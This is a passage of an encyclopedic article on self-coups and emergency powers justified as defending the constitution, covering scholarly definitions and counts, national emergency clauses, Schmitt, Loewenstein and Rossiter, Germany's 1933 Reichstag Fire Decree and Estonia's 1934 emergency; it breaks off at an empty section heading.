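# Self-coups and emergency decrees justified as defending the constitutional order

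## What a self-coup is and how emergency powers are meant to work

A self-coup, or *autogolpe* in Spanish, occurs when a leader already in office rapidly and unlawfully takes power from the other branches of the state. Typically, a president sends troops to close the congress, or dismisses the highest court's judges and rules by decree. The Spanish word became widely known after President Alberto Fujimori of Peru dissolved Congress in 1992, but the practice is much older. Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte, the elected president of the French Second Republic, dissolved the National Assembly on 2 December 1851 and became emperor a year later.

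Many leaders who carry out a self-coup announce that they are rescuing the constitution, or democracy itself, from communists, terrorists, corrupt legislators or agents of a foreign power. Such a statement is a defence claim. It may be sincere, or it may be a pretext, a stated reason that is not the real one. A pretext can cite a real event, such as a riot that had little to do with why the president closed parliament.

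Leaders can make their claim to be defending the constitution sound lawful because most constitutions allow for emergencies. In a state of emergency, the executive gains extra powers for a limited time to meet a grave threat. It may issue emergency decrees, which are executive orders with the force of law. Under martial law, the most severe form of emergency, the armed forces take over some civilian functions.

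### Telling a self-coup from its neighbours

*The Trump Self-Coup Attempt* (Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze, 2022) defines a self-coup as an organised, illegal and coercive act that a president or prime minister starts against a legislature or a court in order to keep or enlarge power. The definition is based on the difference from a military coup, in which the chief executive is the victim. Soldiers may carry out a self-coup, since a president has few means of coercion of his own, but they do not start it. Some researchers think self-coups resemble coups too little to share the name. Marshall and Marshall (2019), in *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2018 Codebook*, define a coup as the forceful seizure of executive office by a dissident faction of the elite, so they list "auto-coups" among the events that are not coups.

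Even with these definitions, experts classify the same event differently. The Cline Center, a research group at the University of Illinois that maintains a large list of coups, initially classified the storming of the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 as an attempted coup by dissidents. Pion-Berlin and colleagues call it a failed self-coup because they hold that President Donald Trump instigated the crowd. The political scientists Chin and Wright, who built the Colpus dataset of coups, also record a self-coup attempt by Trump, but they cite his pressure on local officials and his vice president to overturn the election result.

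Speed and coercion separate the self-coup from executive aggrandizement, the gradual weakening of checks by an elected leader. For example, the leader's party may pass a law that lets the government choose judges, then another that restricts the press, and each step may be legal. Laebens (2023), in *Beyond Democratic Backsliding*, proposes a stricter test for aggrandizement than most. The leader must weaken both the checks from other parts of the state (courts, legislature, auditors) and the checks from voters and the opposition, more or less at the same time, without suspending democratic institutions altogether. She requires both because a change to only one might be an honest institutional experiment, an explanation that is harder to accept when a leader weakens the courts while also tilting the next election. In a self-coup, on her account, the leader instead uses force to shut institutions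 down at once.

A lawful state of emergency is the hardest case to distinguish from a self-coup. The Cline Center's definition, as Pion-Berlin and colleagues quote it, covers a chief executive who takes extraordinary powers beyond those the constitution already provides for emergencies. A president who declares an emergency and stays within its limits has therefore not committed a self-coup. Pion-Berlin and colleagues go further and treat the legal use of a state of emergency as aggrandizement at most, even when the leader uses a crisis as an excuse. Yet they also report that presidents in Indonesia, Gambia and Ecuador declared states of emergency to justify closing legislatures and courts, and they count all three as attempted self-coups. An observer can therefore conclude little from the declaration alone and has to compare what the leader does with what the emergency clause permits.

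Legality is also a difficult criterion because a leader can arrange it in advance. Chin and Wright leave out the Bolivian president Evo Morales, who got past his term limit in 2017 with the approval of the legislature and the courts, because the procedure was constitutional. That rule is defensible, but it also excludes a leader who fills the court with loyalists before asking for its approval. Zhu (2024), in *Autocoups Redefined*, by contrast, defines an autocoup as the illegitimate extension of a leader's time in office. The coding ignores whether the extension looked legal, on the ground that nobody can legitimately rewrite the rules of succession for his own benefit. This definition includes Vladimir Putin's exchange of offices with Dmitry Medvedev in 2008 and any election that the incumbent wins with more than 90 per cent of the vote. Oddly, it excludes a president who strips parliament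 of its powers but leaves when his term expires.

### How the definition changes the count

Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, found 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022, drawing on eight existing datasets and his own research. To count, an act had to be sudden and illegal, and the sitting leader had to take a direct part in it. Another 90 incidents came close but did not fully meet these criteria, so slightly looser criteria could add dozens of cases.

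Baturo and Tolstrup (2023), in *Incumbent takeovers*, recorded a much larger number, 495 takeovers by 279 leaders in 132 countries between 1918 and 2019. An incumbent takeover is any expansion of power by a sitting leader beyond the constitution's limits, whether sudden or gradual. Their own definition is broader and covers any significant reduction of the formal or informal constraints on a ruling executive. They apply it to democracies and autocracies alike, so Viktor Orbán's gradual expansion of power in Hungary and Xi Jinping's growing authority in China both count. Their 495 and Goldsmith's 147 are therefore counts of different things, though Goldsmith describes self-coups as overlapping with incumbent takeovers.

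A third figure, 148 self-coup attempts since 1946, often appears without a definition. Of these attempts, 110 took place in autocracies and 38 in democracies. The figure goes back to an article by David Nakamura in the *Washington Post* of 5 January 2021, so it cannot cover anything after the first days of that year. The dataset behind it is unclear. Goldsmith's appeared almost four years later and starts in 1950, and Chin and Wright say that they compiled theirs over the three years before December 2024. The closeness of the 147 and 148 counts may well be chance, because they cover different periods and the coding rules behind the newspaper figure are unknown.

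| Source | What it counts | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laebens | Executive aggrandizement by elected leaders in democracies | 1989–2019 | 26 |
| Pion-Berlin and colleagues | Self-coups in all regimes, after recoding the Cline Center's list | 1951–2021 | 31 |
| Chin and Wright | Self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders | 1945–2024 | 46 |
| Goldsmith | Self-coups in all regimes | 1950–2022 | 147 |
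| *Washington Post* | Self-coup attempts in all regimes | 1946 to January 2021 | 148 |
| Baturo and Tolstrup | Incumbent takeovers in all regimes | 1918–2019 | 495 |

The success rate of self-coups also depends on which cases are counted, so any quoted rate should name the list it comes from. According to Chin and Wright, more than four in five self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders succeed. Pion-Berlin and colleagues found that self-coups succeeded in two of seven cases under presidential democracies, both cases under parliamentary democracies, and 18 of 21 cases under dictatorships. Nine democratic cases are too few for a reliable rate. Chin and Wright's larger set also includes quieter methods, such as interfering with elections and attacking opposition parties, which may fail less often than sending soldiers into the legislature.

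In Chin and Wright's data, a third of all self-coup attempts by elected leaders took place in the decade before December 2024. They also find that self-coups have overtaken military coups as the leading cause of democratic breakdown since the early 1990s. Some of the apparent growth may nonetheless reflect changes in how people use the word "coup". *Coup with Adjectives* (Marsteintredet and Malamud, 2019) showed that in Latin America, phrases such as "parliamentary coup" became more common in public and scholarly debate while coups themselves became rarer.

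By Chin and Wright's count, only about a quarter of self-coup attempts in democracies involved a declaration of emergency, and roughly one leader in five suspended or annulled the constitution. Attempts that use emergency declarations deserve separate study because the leader is imitating a lawful procedure, so an outsider can compare the leader's actions with what that procedure requires.

### The parts of an emergency clause

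A well-drafted emergency clause specifies what event triggers an emergency, who declares it, whom that person must consult, and who must approve it. It also specifies how long the emergency lasts, what is off limits to the government during it, and who can end it. Constitutions differ a great deal on these points, as Section 37 of South Africa's 1996 constitution and Article 16 of France's 1958 constitution illustrate.

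| Part | South Africa, Section 37 | France, Article 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | War, invasion, insurrection, disorder, natural disaster or another public emergency threatens the life of the nation, and a declaration is necessary to restore peace and order | A serious and immediate threat to the institutions, the nation's independence, its territory or its treaty commitments, together with an interruption in the regular working of the constitutional authorities |
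| Who declares | The executive, under an Act of Parliament | The president |
| Whom to consult | No requirement in the section | The prime minister, the presidents of both houses and the Constitutional Council |
| Who approves | The National Assembly, for anything beyond 21 days | Nobody |
| Time limit | 21 days, then extensions of up to three months; the first needs a majority of members, later ones 60 per cent | None; the Constitutional Council can review the need after 30 days on request and does so itself after 60 |
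| What stays protected | Life and human dignity in full, several other rights in part | Parliament sits as of right, and the president may not dissolve the National Assembly |
| Who can end it | The Assembly, by refusing an extension; any competent court, by finding the declaration invalid | The president; the Council gives only a public opinion |

The South African text gives control to oversight bodies, meaning parliaments, courts and other institutions with the legal power to limit or end an emergency. It also requires more members to vote for continuing the emergency the longer it lasts. The French text leaves the decision to end the emergency to the president. Charles de Gaulle is the only president to have used it, in April 1961, when four generals seized Algiers in revolt against his policy of Algerian self-determination. The revolt collapsed within days, but de Gaulle kept the powers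 until the end of September. The Constitutional Council had no power of periodic review until a 2008 amendment. The episode was not a self-coup, because parliament went on sitting and de Gaulle gave the powers back, but it shows how long an emergency can outlast the event that triggered it when the person who declared it also decides when it ends.

Both texts rely on parliament being able to meet. Members can vote on approval only if they can reach the chamber, and a court can annul a decree only while its judges hold office. Some drafters tried to prevent parliament from being closed. Article 116 of Spain's 1978 constitution, for example, forbids dissolving the lower house during an emergency and calls both houses into session automatically if they are not already sitting. A leader who uses emergency powers to close the legislature exceeds those powers and also removes the body that was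 supposed to end them, so the time limit then depends on his willingness to observe it.

### The international standard

Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty that binds most states, sets conditions for derogation, the temporary suspension of treaty obligations. A state may derogate only during a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation and that the government has officially proclaimed. The measures it takes may go only as far as the situation strictly requires. They must also comply with the state's other duties under international law, and they may not discriminate solely on the ground of race, colour, sex, language, religion or social origin.

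Even in an emergency, a government may not take life arbitrarily, torture, hold people in slavery or servitude, jail people merely for failing to fulfil a contract, punish acts that were not crimes when committed, deny anyone recognition as a person before the law, or suspend freedom of thought, conscience and religion. A state that derogates must immediately tell the other parties, through the UN Secretary-General, which provisions it has suspended and why, and notify them again when the suspension ends.

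The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, added in its General Comment 29 of 2001 that the measures must be exceptional and temporary, and that a derogation must aim mainly to restore normal conditions in which the state again respects the Covenant in full. A measure that makes it harder to return to normal fails this test of purpose, no matter how grave the emergency is.

Article 4 still leaves a gap in protection against self-coups. Its list of rights that can never be suspended protects individuals against the worst abuses but omits freedom of expression, freedom of assembly, and the right to vote and take part in public affairs. A government may suspend these rights if it shows that doing so is strictly necessary. The article also does not require parliament to remain in session. The American Convention on Human Rights of 1969 is stricter. Under its Article 27, no emergency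 can suspend the right to participate in government or the judicial guarantees that protect such non-suspendable rights.

### Schmitt, Loewenstein and Rossiter

The theory behind these provisions mostly dates from 1920 to 1950, when several European democracies fell. The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi Party, supplied its vocabulary in *Dictatorship* (1921). In Schmitt's account, an existing authority appoints a "commissarial dictator" to carry out a specific task, such as ending a revolt. The model is the Roman dictator, a magistrate who served for at most six months. The commissarial dictator may set legal rules aside as far as the task requires. The constitution remains valid while suspended, because he suspends it to preserve it, and his authority ends when the task is done.

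In a sovereign dictatorship, by contrast, the dictator seeks to remove the whole existing order and claims to act for the people's constituent power, their power to make a constitution. Since the old constitution cannot authorise its own abolition, he appeals to one that does not yet exist. Schmitt's chief example was the French National Convention, which drew up a constitution in 1793, postponed it, and governed by revolutionary decree.

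The distinction is clear in theory but hard to apply at the time, because it depends on which constitution is in force at the end. A leader can also begin in one role and finish in the other, as in Maxwell Cameron's 1998 definition of the self-coup, quoted by Zhu. The executive temporarily suspends the constitution, dissolves congress and rules by decree until new legislative elections and a referendum ratify a system with broader executive power. The suspension looks commissarial, and by the time the referendum makes it clear that the executive is replacing the constitutional order rather than protecting it, the old congress has gone.

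Karl Loewenstein, a German jurist who had emigrated to the United States, named the doctrine of militant democracy in his two-part article "Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights" (1937). The doctrine holds that a democracy may restrict those who use its freedoms to destroy it. He argued that fascism was less an ideology than a technique for winning power, one that depended on its opponents' tolerance. In his view, fascist parties used free speech, free assembly and seats in parliament to discredit the system that guaranteed them, while democrats who took legality too literally failed to stop them. Loewenstein surveyed the laws European states were using against these parties, including bans on private militias and political uniforms, and he thought the effort worth making even at "the risk and cost of violating fundamental principles".

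Loewenstein's argument has much merit as a reading of the 1930s, but it is weak on who should apply the doctrine. He wanted disciplined authority in the hands of liberal-minded men, a standard that includes no procedure for checking whether rulers meet it. The laws he collected were also aimed chiefly at movements trying to get into government. They help much less against someone already in office, who can describe the opposition in Loewenstein's own terms.

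Clinton Rossiter, an American political scientist, tried to supply the missing procedure in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948). He examined crisis government in ancient Rome, Germany, France, Britain and the United States, and concluded that democracies cannot do without it. He then set eleven criteria for a constitutional dictatorship. At the start, it must be necessary to preserve the state and its constitutional order, someone other than the future dictator must decide to begin it, and there must be specific provisions for ending it. While it lasts, officials must act under legal authority, restrict rights and change procedures no more than the crisis requires, and adopt nothing permanent in character or effect. The government must include people from every part of the citizenry that wants to defend the constitutional order, and those who act under the dictatorship must remain answerable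 for what they do. Someone other than the dictator must decide when to end it, it must not outlast the crisis, and the return to earlier conditions must be as complete as possible.

The rule that nobody should award himself emergency powers is probably the most useful of Rossiter's eleven criteria, and modern constitutions often break it. Article 16 of the French constitution does so outright. Section 37 of South Africa's constitution lets the executive act first and brings the Assembly in within 21 days. Many drafters make this concession to speed because a parliament may not be able to meet on the night of an invasion. Spain comes closer to following the rule for its gravest category of emergency, the state of siege, which only the lower house can declare, by absolute majority and on the government's proposal. Rossiter's criteria also have no enforcer. A conscientious government can follow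 them and others can use them to judge its conduct, but a leader bent on keeping power can ignore them as easily as he ignores the constitution.

All three writers leave one difficulty unsolved. Loewenstein feared that a determined minority could lawfully bring down a constitution that gave its officers no means of defending it. But if a constitution does provide those means, the same officers hold both the powers and a respectable language for using them. A president who wants to be rid of parliament can copy the grounds for acting word for word from the emergency clause, call his opponents enemies of democracy, and promise a return to normal once the danger has passed. On the first day, his proclamation could be nearly identical to that of a president facing a real insurrection. Germany's Reichstag Fire Decree of February 1933, presented as a defence against communist violence, rested on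 an emergency article in a democratic constitution.

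## Germany 1933: the Reichstag Fire Decree

Article 48 of Germany's 1919 Weimar constitution allowed the president to take whatever measures were necessary to restore public safety and order if they were in serious danger, with the help of the army if needed. He could also temporarily suspend seven basic rights. He had to inform the Reichstag, the national parliament, of any measures he took and withdraw them if it demanded. The article left the details to a later law, which parliament never passed, partly because President Paul von Hindenburg resisted any limit on his emergency powers.

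German governments used Article 48 heavily. By 1921 President Friedrich Ebert, a Social Democrat, had signed more than a dozen decrees that suspended basic rights and transferred executive power in particular districts or regions, mostly in response to left-wing unrest. In September 1923 he declared a similar emergency nationwide, which lasted five months. After 1930, chancellors without a parliamentary majority governed largely by emergency decree. Officials and newspapers were therefore used to emergency rule when Adolf Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, at the head of a coalition with conservatives. But the power to issue these decrees belonged to the president, so Hitler needed the signature of Ebert's successor, Paul von Hindenburg.

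### The takeover of Prussia

The closest precedent for the Reichstag Fire Decree came seven months earlier. Prussia, by far the largest German state, had its own police and a government led by Social Democrats. On 20 July 1932 Hindenburg issued a decree under Article 48 that made the chancellor, Franz von Papen, commissioner for Prussia with authority over its government. The stated reason was that the Prussian ministers could not or would not control political violence. A second decree on the same day placed Berlin and the surrounding province under a military emergency in case anyone resisted. Hindenburg lifted the military emergency after six days but left the commissioner in place.

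The Prussian ministers challenged the takeover in court, and the constitutional court ruled on their case on 25 October 1932. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE therefore goes too far in holding that no legal body could assess whether the president's acts complied with the constitution. But the ruling came three months after the takeover and left the ministers with only residual powers, which a further decree took away on 6 February 1933.

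*Die Reichstagsbrandverordnung* (Raithel and Strenge 2000), a close comparison of the fire decree with its predecessors, treats the takeover of Prussia as a condition of the decree's success. In January 1924 the army chief, Hans von Seeckt, had called a state of emergency run by civilian authorities a blunt weapon, because the states controlled the police. By February 1933 the national government controlled the police in Prussia, and Nazi-dominated governments ran six smaller states. Hermann Göring, the Nazi in charge of the Prussian interior ministry, had also made the SA, the party's paramilitary force, an auxiliary police. Hitler could therefore enforce a nationwide state of emergency without asking the army for help.

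### From the fire to the signature

The Reichstag caught fire shortly after 9 p.m. on 27 February, six days before a national election. Police arrested Marinus van der Lubbe, a 24-year-old Dutchman with a communist past, inside the building. Göring blamed the Communist Party that night.

By about 11 p.m. Hitler, Göring, the propaganda chief Joseph Goebbels and the interior minister Wilhelm Frick had met at the burning building, and an order had gone out to arrest all Communist deputies and officials and ban all Communist newspapers. The arrests began before the Reichstag Fire Decree existed, so police at first relied on a narrower decree of 4 February that restricted the press and public meetings. Papen, now vice-chancellor, had been dining nearby with President Hindenburg. He hurried to the scene but stayed out of the meeting and went to inform Hindenburg.

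The leaders then moved to the Prussian interior ministry, where Papen joined them. Ludwig Grauert, who ran the ministry's police department, later recalled proposing an emergency decree "against arson and acts of terror". Raithel and Strenge think he wanted a legal basis for the arrests already under way. The national interior ministry drafted the decree. Its files on the decree have not survived, but several of its officials had worked with Article 48 since the early 1920s.

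The cabinet met at about 11 the next morning. Göring reported on terror plans that police had supposedly found at Communist headquarters on 23 February. The short web history *Reichstag Fire Decree* quotes Hitler as telling the ministers that the confrontation with the Communists could not be "made dependent on judicial considerations". Frick then presented a draft, explaining that he had first meant to expand the decree of 4 February but had instead modelled the draft on the Berlin emergency of July 1932. The justice minister, Franz Gürtner, asked for additional offences, including the use of poison as a means of terror, and largely got them.

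Papen objected only to the clause on taking over state governments, which he expected the southern states to resist. Around midday Bavaria's envoys in Berlin warned Munich of the plan, and the Bavarian prime minister, Heinrich Held, telegraphed Hindenburg that Bavaria did not need a state of emergency. When the cabinet met again at 4.15 p.m., Papen proposed that the president should decide on each takeover, which would have kept a check outside Hitler's cabinet. He soon gave this up and settled for a change of wording that gave the power to the national government instead of the interior minister, leaving the decision with the cabinet Hitler led.

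Hindenburg signed soon after the meeting, which lasted about three hours. At about 7.45 p.m. Frick was discussing the decree with representatives of the states. Less than an hour later Held's office took down a reassuring telegram in which Hindenburg said he did not intend a state of emergency for the whole country, only a special decree against Communist activities. The whole process took less than 24 hours, and there is no sign that anyone outside the government examined Göring's evidence before the president signed.

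### What the decree ordered

The "Decree of the Reich President for the Protection of People and State" has six short sections. In the English translation published by GHDI, a collection of documents on German history, the preamble justifies the decree as "a defensive measure against Communist acts of violence that endanger the state". None of the six sections limits its use to Communists.

Section 1 of the decree suspended "until further notice" all seven rights that Article 48 allowed the president to suspend: personal liberty, the inviolability of the home, the privacy of post and telephone, freedom of expression, freedom of assembly, freedom of association and the protection of property. Section 2 allowed the national government to take over the powers of a state's highest authority temporarily if the state failed to take the measures needed to restore order. The national government itself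 judged whether a state had failed. Section 3 required state and local authorities to obey orders issued under Section 2.

Section 4 punished disobedience with at least a month in prison or a fine of 150 to 15,000 reichsmarks, and with death if it caused someone's death. Section 5 replaced life imprisonment with the death penalty for high treason, arson, poisoning, flooding, causing explosions and damaging railways. It also allowed a death sentence for plotting to kill members of the government, for serious rioting with weapons and for taking political hostages. Section 6 brought the decree into force the day it was issued.

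Much of the decree had precedents. Section 1 repeated, almost word for word, a clause that officials had written in the summer of 1919 as a template for emergencies. Most earlier decrees also used the phrase "until further notice," which some historians have treated as a break with the constitution's requirement that suspensions be temporary. A comparison with the decree's two nearest predecessors shows where it did differ.

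| | 26 September 1923 | 20 July 1932 (Berlin) | 28 February 1933 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | Restore public safety and order | Restore public safety and order | Defence against Communist violence |
| Area | Whole country | Berlin and Brandenburg | Whole country |
| Who held executive power | Defence minister, who could delegate it to commanders | Defence minister, who could delegate it to commanders | National government, with no special office in between |
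| Judicial safeguards for detainees | Missing at first, added after three months | Missing | Missing |
| Special courts | On request | On request | Not in the decree; created separately on 21 March |
| End | February 1924 | After six days | 1945 |

The most important innovation was Section 2, which gave the national government a general power to displace state authorities, so it could act against a disobedient state without the president. Earlier civilian emergencies had covered particular regions and worked through appointed commissioners. Frick assured Bavaria's representative that the decree would make such commissioners unnecessary. Within weeks the government used Section 2, together with SA pressure in the streets, to replace the remaining independent state governments.

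### What the decree left out

People the police detained under the decree had no right to see a judge. A law of December 1916, passed after complaints about wartime detention, had required a judge to hear detainees by the day after their arrest. It had also allowed them to consult a lawyer at any time and appeal to a complaints body. Ebert's decrees of 1919 to 1921 had applied these rules.

Raithel and Strenge show that the safeguards missing in 1933 were also missing from the nationwide decree of 1923 and the Berlin decree of 1932, so the Nazis had precedents for leaving them out. Arnold Brecht, a former senior official who had helped write several of the earlier decrees, had argued in exile in 1944 that the omission was a terrible gap and the first since 1916. Historians repeated his mistake for decades.

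The omission had been easier to correct in 1923. After many complaints about detention, the Social Democrats in the Reichstag asked for the safeguard, and a new government added it in December. In 1933 no parliament was sitting to request it. The law that Article 48 called for could have fixed minimum rights for detainees in advance, so that drafters could not omit them under pressure. A determined government might still have ignored that law.

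The decree also lacked the usual clause limiting its harsher penalties to crimes committed after its publication. Arson carried a life sentence when van der Lubbe was arrested, and Hitler wanted him executed. Hindenburg refused to change the penalty retroactively by decree. On 29 March the government, which no longer needed his signature, made the change by law.

Because the decree set up no special courts, the *Frankfurter Zeitung*, a liberal newspaper, inferred that independent judges would still check the police. Other papers compared the decree with the emergency of 1923, which had ended. Several relied on official assurances that the government planned no takeover of the states. Many commentators thus judged the decree by its precedents and found it familiar. Most of its wording supported that reading, but they had less reason to trust the people who would apply it.

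### Why the Reichstag did not demand repeal

The main safeguard in Article 48 was the Reichstag's right to demand the repeal of a decree, but the president could prevent this by dissolving the Reichstag. In July 1930, when a majority demanded the repeal of an emergency budget decree, Hindenburg dissolved parliament and soon issued a new version of the decree. He dissolved it again on 1 February 1933 at Hitler's request, with elections due on 5 March, so there was no Reichstag to demand repeal when he signed the fire decree.

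The Reichstag had also been dissolved when the Berlin decree of July 1932 was issued, though that decree lasted only six days. Spain's ban on dissolving parliament during an emergency would not have prevented the 1933 dissolution, because Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag before the fire. But the Spanish constitution also gives the powers of a dissolved house to a standing committee, which covers that situation.

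Meanwhile, the police and the SA used the decree to change the political balance. According to GHDI's *Verordnung des Reichspräsidenten zum Schutz von Volk und Staat*, they arrested thousands of Communists and Social Democrats and banned their meetings and newspapers, while the Nazi campaign continued undisturbed. On 3 March the Prussian interior ministry extended the decree to everyone who worked with the Communists or supported their aims "even if only indirectly", which removed what little limit the preamble had set.

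Despite the decree, the Nazis won only about 44 per cent of the vote on 5 March. Their conservative allies won 8 per cent, which gave the government a narrow majority, enough to defeat any demand to repeal the decree but too small to change the constitution. It is hard to say how far the decree affected the result. It silenced opponents, but its brutal use may also have put some voters off.

The government then proposed the Enabling Act, which allowed the cabinet to make laws without the Reichstag, including laws that departed from the constitution. Such a bill needed a two-thirds majority. It passed on 23 March by 444 votes to 94, with SA men in and around the opera house where the deputies met. Of the 647 members, 109 were absent, including 26 Social Democrats and all 81 Communists, who were in custody, in hiding or abroad. The Social Democrats who attended cast all 94 votes against.

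The 444 votes in favour were more than two-thirds of the full 647 members, so the absences alone did not decide the vote. But excluding the 81 Communists took away the Catholic Centre Party's power to block the bill. The government sought the Centre's 72 votes with promises and threats. Had the Centre alone switched sides, the bill would still have passed, with 372 of the 538 votes cast, or 69 per cent. If the Communists had also been there to vote no, the share would have fallen to 60 per cent and the bill would have failed.

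The Enabling Act made the Reichstag's right to demand the repeal of a decree useless, because the cabinet could now enact the same measures as law. It also freed Hitler from his dependence on the president's emergency powers. The sequence fits the definition of an incumbent takeover better than that of a self-coup, because Hitler did not close parliament by force, and the president, the cabinet and the deputies each gave formal approval. By March, however, the government had jailed some of the deputies who could have voted against the act.

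### Who set the fire

Van der Lubbe said he had acted alone, to protest the condition of German workers. In December 1933 the supreme court in Leipzig convicted him but acquitted the four Communists on trial with him, including the party's leader in the Reichstag. Van der Lubbe was executed in January 1934.

For years after the war, many writers held the Nazis responsible for the fire. A 1956 inquiry in the journal *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte* mainly blamed Goebbels and regarded Göring as at least complicit, on the ground that the party needed a sensation before the election. Then Fritz Tobias, an official who researched the case privately, argued in the magazine *Der Spiegel* that van der Lubbe had acted alone. The historian Hans Mommsen supported him in 1964, and most historians now accept that conclusion, though a minority still argues for Nazi involvement.

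According to the historian Martin Moll, Mommsen worked in 1962 to stop the publication of a manuscript critical of Tobias and proposed putting pressure on its author's employer. Mommsen's old institute later called such methods completely unacceptable by scholarly standards. The episode is a good reason to be wary of how the consensus formed, but it is not evidence about who lit the fire.

The speed of the decree proves little about who set the Reichstag fire. Walther Hofer, who believed the Nazis did, claimed that officials must have prepared the decree long in advance because it appeared the next morning. It actually appeared that evening, and the drafters had older decrees to copy from.

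The decree gave the police the same powers whoever set the fire, and the supposed Communist uprising was a pretext either way. If van der Lubbe acted alone, the government presented one man's crime as an uprising. If Nazis helped him, they staged the crime as well, a suspicion that also arises over South Korea in 2024. The historian Martin Broszat argued in 1960 that the decree, rather than the arson, was the decisive event. Even proof of a Communist plot would have justified action against the plotters, but hardly the suspension of everyone's rights with no end date. Who set the fire matters more for judging how far ahead Hitler had planned.

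### Fraenkel's reading and the decree's long life

Ernst Fraenkel, a Jewish labour lawyer and Social Democrat, saw the decree applied in German courts. As Scheuerman (2023) recounts, Fraenkel's service in the First World War initially exempted him from the purge of Jewish lawyers, and he practised until 1938 while secretly writing a book on Nazi law. A member of the French embassy got the manuscript out of the country, according to Wildt (2011). It appeared in the United States in 1941 as *The Dual State*.

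Fraenkel argued that two systems existed side by side. In what he called the normative state, statutes and courts continued to regulate contracts, property and most ordinary crime. In the prerogative state, the police and the party acted without legal limits. The regime decided which cases were political, so a matter stayed under the protection of the normative state only as long as the authorities allowed. He called the decree of 28 February the "constitutional charter" of the Third Reich because it had created the prerogative state. In Schmitt's terms, the decree was worded as a commissarial measure but had the effect of a sovereign one.

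The Reichstag Fire Decree was issued as a defense against Communist violence, but officials soon used it to justify measures against church groups and even opponents of vaccination. It also suspended personal liberty, which allowed officials to hold people in "protective custody" without charge or judicial review. These detainees filled the early concentration camps.

Raithel and Strenge object that Fraenkel's phrase for the decree, "constitutional charter", plays down the Enabling Act. The objection is fair for legislation, since the act gave the cabinet its power to make laws. But Fraenkel was describing how the police treated people, and the decree mattered more for that.

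The decree also differed from the Enabling Act in having no time limit. The Act was limited to four years, and the regime renewed it. The regime repealed part of Section 5 of the decree in 1935, and by 1940 the security police were justifying their unlimited powers mainly by their general mission to build the National Socialist state. But the suspension of basic rights, which Hindenburg had signed as a defence against Communist violence, remained in force until the regime fell in 1945.

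## Estonia 1934: an emergency declared against a rising radical movement

In 1934, Estonia's head of government declared an emergency against a radical movement that was outside the government and had a good chance of winning the next election. His claim to be defending the constitution was much more plausible than Hitler's a year earlier, because in Germany the government that issued the emergency decree was itself the main danger to the constitution.

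### The League and its constitution

Estonia's 1920 constitution gave most power to the parliament, the Riigikogu. The country had no president, and its head of government, the State Elder, depended on a parliamentary majority. Cabinets lasted nine and a half months on average. When the Depression came, many voters blamed the parties.

The Estonian War of Independence Veterans' League, known as the Vaps movement, gained most from public anger. Veterans of the 1918–1920 war founded it in 1929, and it later admitted non-veterans. Under its leader, Artur Sirk, it attacked corruption, Marxism and party politics, and demanded a strong presidency. Kasekamp (1996), in *The Politics of Popular Initiative*, traces its rise to a procedure that let citizens put constitutional amendments to a referendum. Voters had already rejected two amendments drafted by parliament, in August 1932 and June 1933. In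 October 1933 they approved the League's amendment by 416,879 votes to 156,891, with 72.7 per cent in favour.

Many of them were voting against the government. In August the State Elder, Jaan Tõnisson, had declared a state of emergency, censored the press and banned the League. Most large newspapers responded by refusing to report on the government for a week, and the League kept campaigning largely unhindered. Ten days before the vote, parliament raised the required quorum to half of all registered voters, which caused more indignation. Tõnisson resigned after the referendum and the emergency ended. Konstantin Päts, a former State Elder who had supported the League's amendment, formed a transitional cabinet to put the new constitution into effect.

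The constitution came into force on 24 January 1934 and required elections within 100 days for a powerful head of state and a smaller parliament. In local elections that month, the League won 41 per cent of the vote in the cities but only about 10 per cent in the rural districts, where it contested just half the constituencies. More than two-thirds of Estonians lived in the countryside, so the results did not show who would win nationally.

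Four men entered the presidential election due on 22 and 23 April, and each needed 10,000 signatures. The signature counts below come from Kenkmann's *No Sensational Disclosures*, a study of foreign diplomats' reports from Estonia. He warns that signatures do not measure popularity, but the League's lead may have alarmed its rivals.

| Candidate | Main backers | Signatures by 11 March | Role on 12 March |
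|---|---|---|---|
| Andres Larka | The League | 52,436 | Went into hiding |
| Johan Laidoner | Settlers' Party and Centre Party | 18,220 | Took command of the armed forces |
| Konstantin Päts | Farmers' Party | 8,969 | Declared the emergency |
| August Rei | Socialist Party | 2,786 | Urged Päts to act |

### The emergency of 12 March

Päts spent several weeks preparing to declare the emergency. In late February, at his proposal, parliament passed a law barring soldiers from political organisations. The government also moved or retired several senior officers, and the interior minister, Johan Müller, drew up a list of the League's leaders. Informants in the political police warned the League. On 8 March its executive instructed the branches to obey the law strictly and, if the police closed them, to stay calm and keep working for an election victory.

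On the afternoon of 12 March, cadets from the military academy secured the seat of government and surrounded the League's headquarters, where police arrested Sirk and other leaders. At a meeting held at about the same time, Päts told his ministers that he was declaring a six-month state of emergency and appointing Laidoner, the commander in the War of Independence, as supreme commander and head of internal security. Of the ministers, only Müller had known in advance. Laidoner banned the League and all political meetings. Over the following weeks police detained at least 886 people, most of them briefly, and met no resistance.

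Päts told parliament on 15 March that the League had been preparing a revolution and that civil war had been close. He also said the people had a "serious illness" and could not make responsible decisions in such an atmosphere. Parliament unanimously approved his measures and agreed to suspend its session temporarily. On 19 March, Päts postponed the elections until the end of the emergency.

The unanimous vote is weak evidence that the danger was real, because most parties stood to gain. The Socialists and the Centre Party were losing voters to the League, Päts led the Farmers' Party, and the Settlers' presidential candidate now commanded the army. Karl Ast, a Socialist leader, later wrote that his party had agreed in October 1933 to support Päts and accept the necessary restrictions if he put the League in its place.

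Kasekamp calls Päts's action a coup d'état because the new constitution allowed neither a supreme commander in peacetime nor the postponement of elections. Both steps went beyond the presidential powers the League had drafted, although other writers have suggested that those powers were used against it. The supreme court might have ruled that Päts had exceeded his powers, but in April 1934 it declined to consider the League's complaints against him. In October 1933, by contrast, it had annulled Tõnisson's closure of the League's Tartu branch for lack of evidence.

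### From six months to a new constitution

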